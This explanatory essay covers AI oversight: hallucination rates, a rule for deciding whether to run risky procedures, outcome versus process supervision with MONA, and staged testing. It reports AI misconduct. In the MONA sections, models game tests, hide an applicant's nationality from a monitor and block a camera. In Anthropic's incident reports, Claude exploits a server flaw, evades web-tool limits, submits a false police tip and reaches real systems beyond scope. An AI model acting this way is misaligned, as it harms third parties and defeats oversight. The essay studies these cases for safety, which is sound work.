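Many confident errors aren't about procedures. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 42 were faulty technical explanations. One agent said an audio component was producing silence and replaced it. The new version compiled, but this didn't show that the old component had caused the silence. An experiment can sometimes test an explanation, as when the cloning team left out one protein at a time. But there is nothing to execute when a model gives the wrong date for a treaty or misreads what a contract requires.

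Artificial Analysis measures errors of this kind with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October ones from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

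| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The two Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its guessing rate times the share it doesn't answer correctly. The highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower, so it didn't answer correctly on more than 21% of the questions. Its guessing rate is 59%, so it answered at least 0.21 × 59%, or about 12%, of all the questions wrongly. The share may be quite different in everyday use, because these questions are meant to be hard.

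A reader can check many such facts against a source, but the source may itself be wrong or out of date. The large differences between models suggest that developers can also reduce guessing. A pass-or-fail score gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses no points by guessing. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Under this score, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

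## When should a procedure be judged before it is run, or not run at all?

Someone has to decide whether to run a proposed procedure at all, because running a faulty one can waste a week in a laboratory or delete a company's records, while a wrong guess on a factual test only loses a model one point.

The main advantage of running a procedure is that the person overseeing the AI system doesn't need to match its expertise. The scientists in the cloning project could count bacterial colonies whether or not they believed GPT-5's explanation of its new reaction. Lean's kernel accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians had a readable account of it.

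People still have to choose the criterion and notice any harm it doesn't measure. A change that speeds up a website by removing its security checks would pass a test of speed. People also have to decide, without any results to go on, whether to run the procedure.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to run a procedure if

p × B > C + H

Here p is the chance that the procedure works, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of the run. H is the expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of damage times its size, summed over all kinds. Harm is a separate term because a procedure can achieve its goal and still do damage.

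Suppose a programmer wants to test a patch in a sandbox, and a company wants to run a script that permanently deletes duplicate customer records. The script might also delete records that the company needs. With invented numbers, the rule works out like this:

| | Patch in a sandbox | Deletion, no backup | Deletion, with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working | 35% | 95% | 95% |
| Benefit if it works | $100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
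| Expected benefit | $35 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Cost of the run | $0.50 | $10 | $110 |
| Expected harm | $0 | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | 2% × $1,000 = $20 |
| Decision | Run | Don't run | Run |

The patch is worth testing if it has more than a 0.5% chance of working. Models tend to overrate their own patches, but an estimate of 70% would lead to the same decision as the true 35%. Paying a programmer to read the patch first would probably cost more than running it.

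The script is far more likely to work than the patch, but the company shouldn't run it without a backup. The expected harm would be low enough only if the chance of losing needed records were below about 0.38%. A reviewer who estimated that chance at 0.2% instead of 2% would calculate an expected harm of $1,000 and approve the run.

Both p and H have to be estimated from the description, because there is no result yet. This requires the kind of judgement that execution was supposed to replace. Current models forecast well enough to help choose which sandboxed experiments to run first, where a mistake wastes a little computing time or delays a good idea. Forecasts of serious harm are harder to trust because such harm is rare, so there are few past cases on which to test the forecaster.

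Limiting the damage is often easier than estimating its probability more accurately. In the last column, the script is just as likely to delete the wrong records, but the company can restore them for $1,000.

The rule is too simple in at least two ways. A failed experiment can still teach something, so its benefit isn't always zero. The people who would benefit may also not be those harmed. If the company saves money and its customers lose their records, a positive total doesn't mean the customers would agree to the risk.

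### Supervising outcomes or process

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can reward it for the results of its actions, or for actions that an overseer judges sensible beforehand. The research organisation Ought (2022) calls these supervising outcomes and supervising process, and argues for process wherever it is practical.

One of its examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Another example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. A system could clarify the question, find studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones, and combine the rest. A person can check each of these steps without waiting to see what the supplements do.

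Ought gives two reasons for preferring to judge process rather than outcomes. First, outcomes arrive too late for some of the most important tasks, such as setting policy or predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. If developers can train AI only on quick results, it will become good at keeping people watching videos before it becomes good at helping them govern. Second, a capable system rewarded for a measured outcome will eventually look for ways to change the measurement, because training will favour tampering with a sensor if that is easier than doing the task.

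For this to work, someone has to divide a long task into short ones that make sense separately, which is difficult. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results almost always does better on any single measure, and that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

Early experiments compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues found in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022) that rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers as feedback on each step, with less human labelling. But they needed feedback on the steps, or a model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well. Lightman and colleagues found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that, on harder problems, a grader trained on ratings of each step was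 better at picking out right answers than one trained on final answers. Answers in both experiments were easy to check and mistakes harmed nobody, so the results are weak evidence about tasks whose outcomes are dangerous or take a long time to appear.

### Rewarding foresight

Grading every step doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if training still adds up the rewards from later steps, because an early action can then earn reward by making a later check easier to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to prevent this.

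In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It may come from a person, a model or even a long research project, but it must not depend on seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

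In one test of the method, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. For a function that decides whether a number is prime, a model could write tests only for 4, 6, 8 and 9. None of these is prime, so a function that always returns "no" would pass.

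Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing correct tests and another for writing code that passes them. If its code passes varied tests 60% of the time and repetitive ones every time, then under ordinary training correct varied tests earn an average of 1.6 points and correct repetitive ones earn 2. With MONA, the second point doesn't count towards the first step, writing the tests. If an overseer adds 0.8 points of approval for varied tests and 0.2 for repetitive ones, they earn 1.8 and 1.2 points, so training favours the varied tests.

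The experiment, with ten training runs for each method, gave similar results. Models given ordinary training earned high rewards by making the tests trivial, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards during training but wrote much better code. MONA still allows execution checks, because the code earns a reward for passing the tests, but that result doesn't count toward the reward for choosing the tests.

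Farquhar and colleagues had similar success in two other settings. In one, a model reviewing loan applications learned under ordinary training to pass on the applicant's nationality in a hidden code that a monitor missed. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. They designed all three settings to provoke this kind of cheating, and their language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how much it would help a current agent on a long task.

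### Winning approval by persuasion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded for approval may learn to win approval instead of making good plans. Their analysis shows that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later rewards, but still gives it an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current action. Letting the agent explain its action first can make this worse. A single undesirable action that looks good, such as flattering a user, would still earn a high reward.

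The objection deserves to be taken seriously because people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after training had rewarded it for persuasive answers, and planners trained with rubrics began adding unnecessary detail. MONA's defenders can reply that one misleading action is easier to detect than a scheme spread over many steps, but this is plausible only if the overseer knows enough to judge the action. If an overseer can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one, ignoring later rewards during training won't change that.

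Relying on foresight also means losing good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited damage.

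Outcome supervision was safe for AlphaGo because the rules of Go define winning completely and a lost game hurts nobody. It is also largely safe for a formal proof whose statement experts have vetted, and fairly safe for a program with good hidden tests, provided the agent can't access the grader. The case for process supervision is stronger when results take years, when a bad result is irreversible, or when the agent can influence the measurement. But it needs an overseer who can recognise a good step. Neither method gives much assurance for a procedure that is both dangerous to run and too difficult to judge.

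Many systems can combine advance judgment with measured results. Ought describes a business adviser that considers only actions a person would approve in advance, then uses a model trained on past results to choose among those that look equally good. The measured results can improve the choice without introducing an action the person would have rejected.

### When a test affects the real world

An agent with internet access can act on real people's systems during a test run, though evaluators usually treat test runs as harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some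 of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. A test that checked only whether Claude had filled in and submitted a form would have passed this run.

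Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given. A test that rewards only completion could encourage the same behaviour.

More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into a simulated system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Because the description of the test was wrong about the executor, anyone who relied on it to estimate the harm would have put the harm near zero.

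These incidents also took a long time to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three. The fourth, from January 2026, was found in August, after staff noticed that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it relied on an AI judge to recognise them, so it can't completely rule out others.

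Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns another set of tests, in which the internet connection was deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

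### What Anthropic changed

After the October review, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring work, according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). Anthropic is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, Fortune reports.

Anthropic had already added a check on individual actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check is useful because an agent chooses its actions as it goes, so nobody can review them all before the run starts. But whether each action runs now depends on a model's judgement, and the classifier can wrongly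 block an action or wrongly allow one.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic thinks it would have helped to state which systems the agent could use, what it could do there and where the network's limits were. But ordinary users give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers. Turning off the internet prevents damage during the test, but the test then provides less evidence about how the agent will behave on live websites. Testing on copies of real sites can provide some of that evidence.

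### Running a procedure in stages

Instead of making one decision about a risky procedure, an overseer can make several, starting where a failure does the least damage. Each stage provides evidence for deciding on the next:

| Stage | Possible damage | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Wasted computing time | The description is complete enough to run |
| Sandbox | Little, unless the isolation fails | The procedure works in the simulator, even with somewhat different assumptions, and someone has tested the isolation |
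| Small trial | Real but limited | The procedure passes unseen tests, the log shows no attempts to get around restrictions, and staff have practised stopping and undoing it |
| Full use | Everything at stake | Benefits and harms measured in the trial satisfy the decision rule |

For the deletion script, the first stage could be a dry run that lists the records it would delete, and the second could be a run on a copy of the database. In a small trial, the script could then hide 100 records for a month instead of deleting them, so that staff can restore any that someone needs. The company would let the script delete the rest only after this trial and a backup.

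Before an agent starts, a program inside the sandbox can test the isolation by trying to contact an outside address. The run should go ahead only if the attempt fails. This check would probably have exposed the outside connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the instructions wrongly stated that there was none.

It also helps to review a few runs before starting the rest. If each run of the Mythos 5 test had an independent 9-in-43 chance of going beyond its scope, the chance of seeing at least one such run among the first ten would be

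1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

So a reviewer who read those ten records before allowing more runs would probably have caught the problem, though perhaps only after it had affected someone.

Rare harms need much larger trials. If n independent runs cause no harm, the true harm rate h could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which comes from solving (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05. After 300 harmless runs, h could still be 1%. If each harmful run costs $20 to put right, that rate adds $0.20 to the average cost of a run, which may be acceptable. If each costs $500,000, it adds $5,000. Reducing that to $5 would require a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 harmless runs to demonstrate.

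No small trial can provide that evidence, so the overseer needs a reason to think the damage can't happen. For example, an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, however it reasons, as long as the permission system works. Checking such limits is a form of process supervision, but it examines what the agent is able to do instead of how good its plan is, and a person can often do it without understanding the plan.

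A trial's results also apply only to similar conditions. An agent that behaved well on 300 simple forms may behave differently on one it can't complete, since persistence appears when the agent is stuck. The trial should therefore include tasks that are impossible within the rules, where the agent should stop. A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage, because the evidence came from the old one.

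Some procedures can't be tried on a small scale. Releasing even a few insects with a gene designed to spread through the wild population may have effects that don't stay small, and nobody may be able to recall the insects. The decision to release them has to rest on the procedure's description, simulations and experiments in sealed cages. If that evidence can't show that the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, nobody should release the insects, even if that means never learning whether the plan would have worked.
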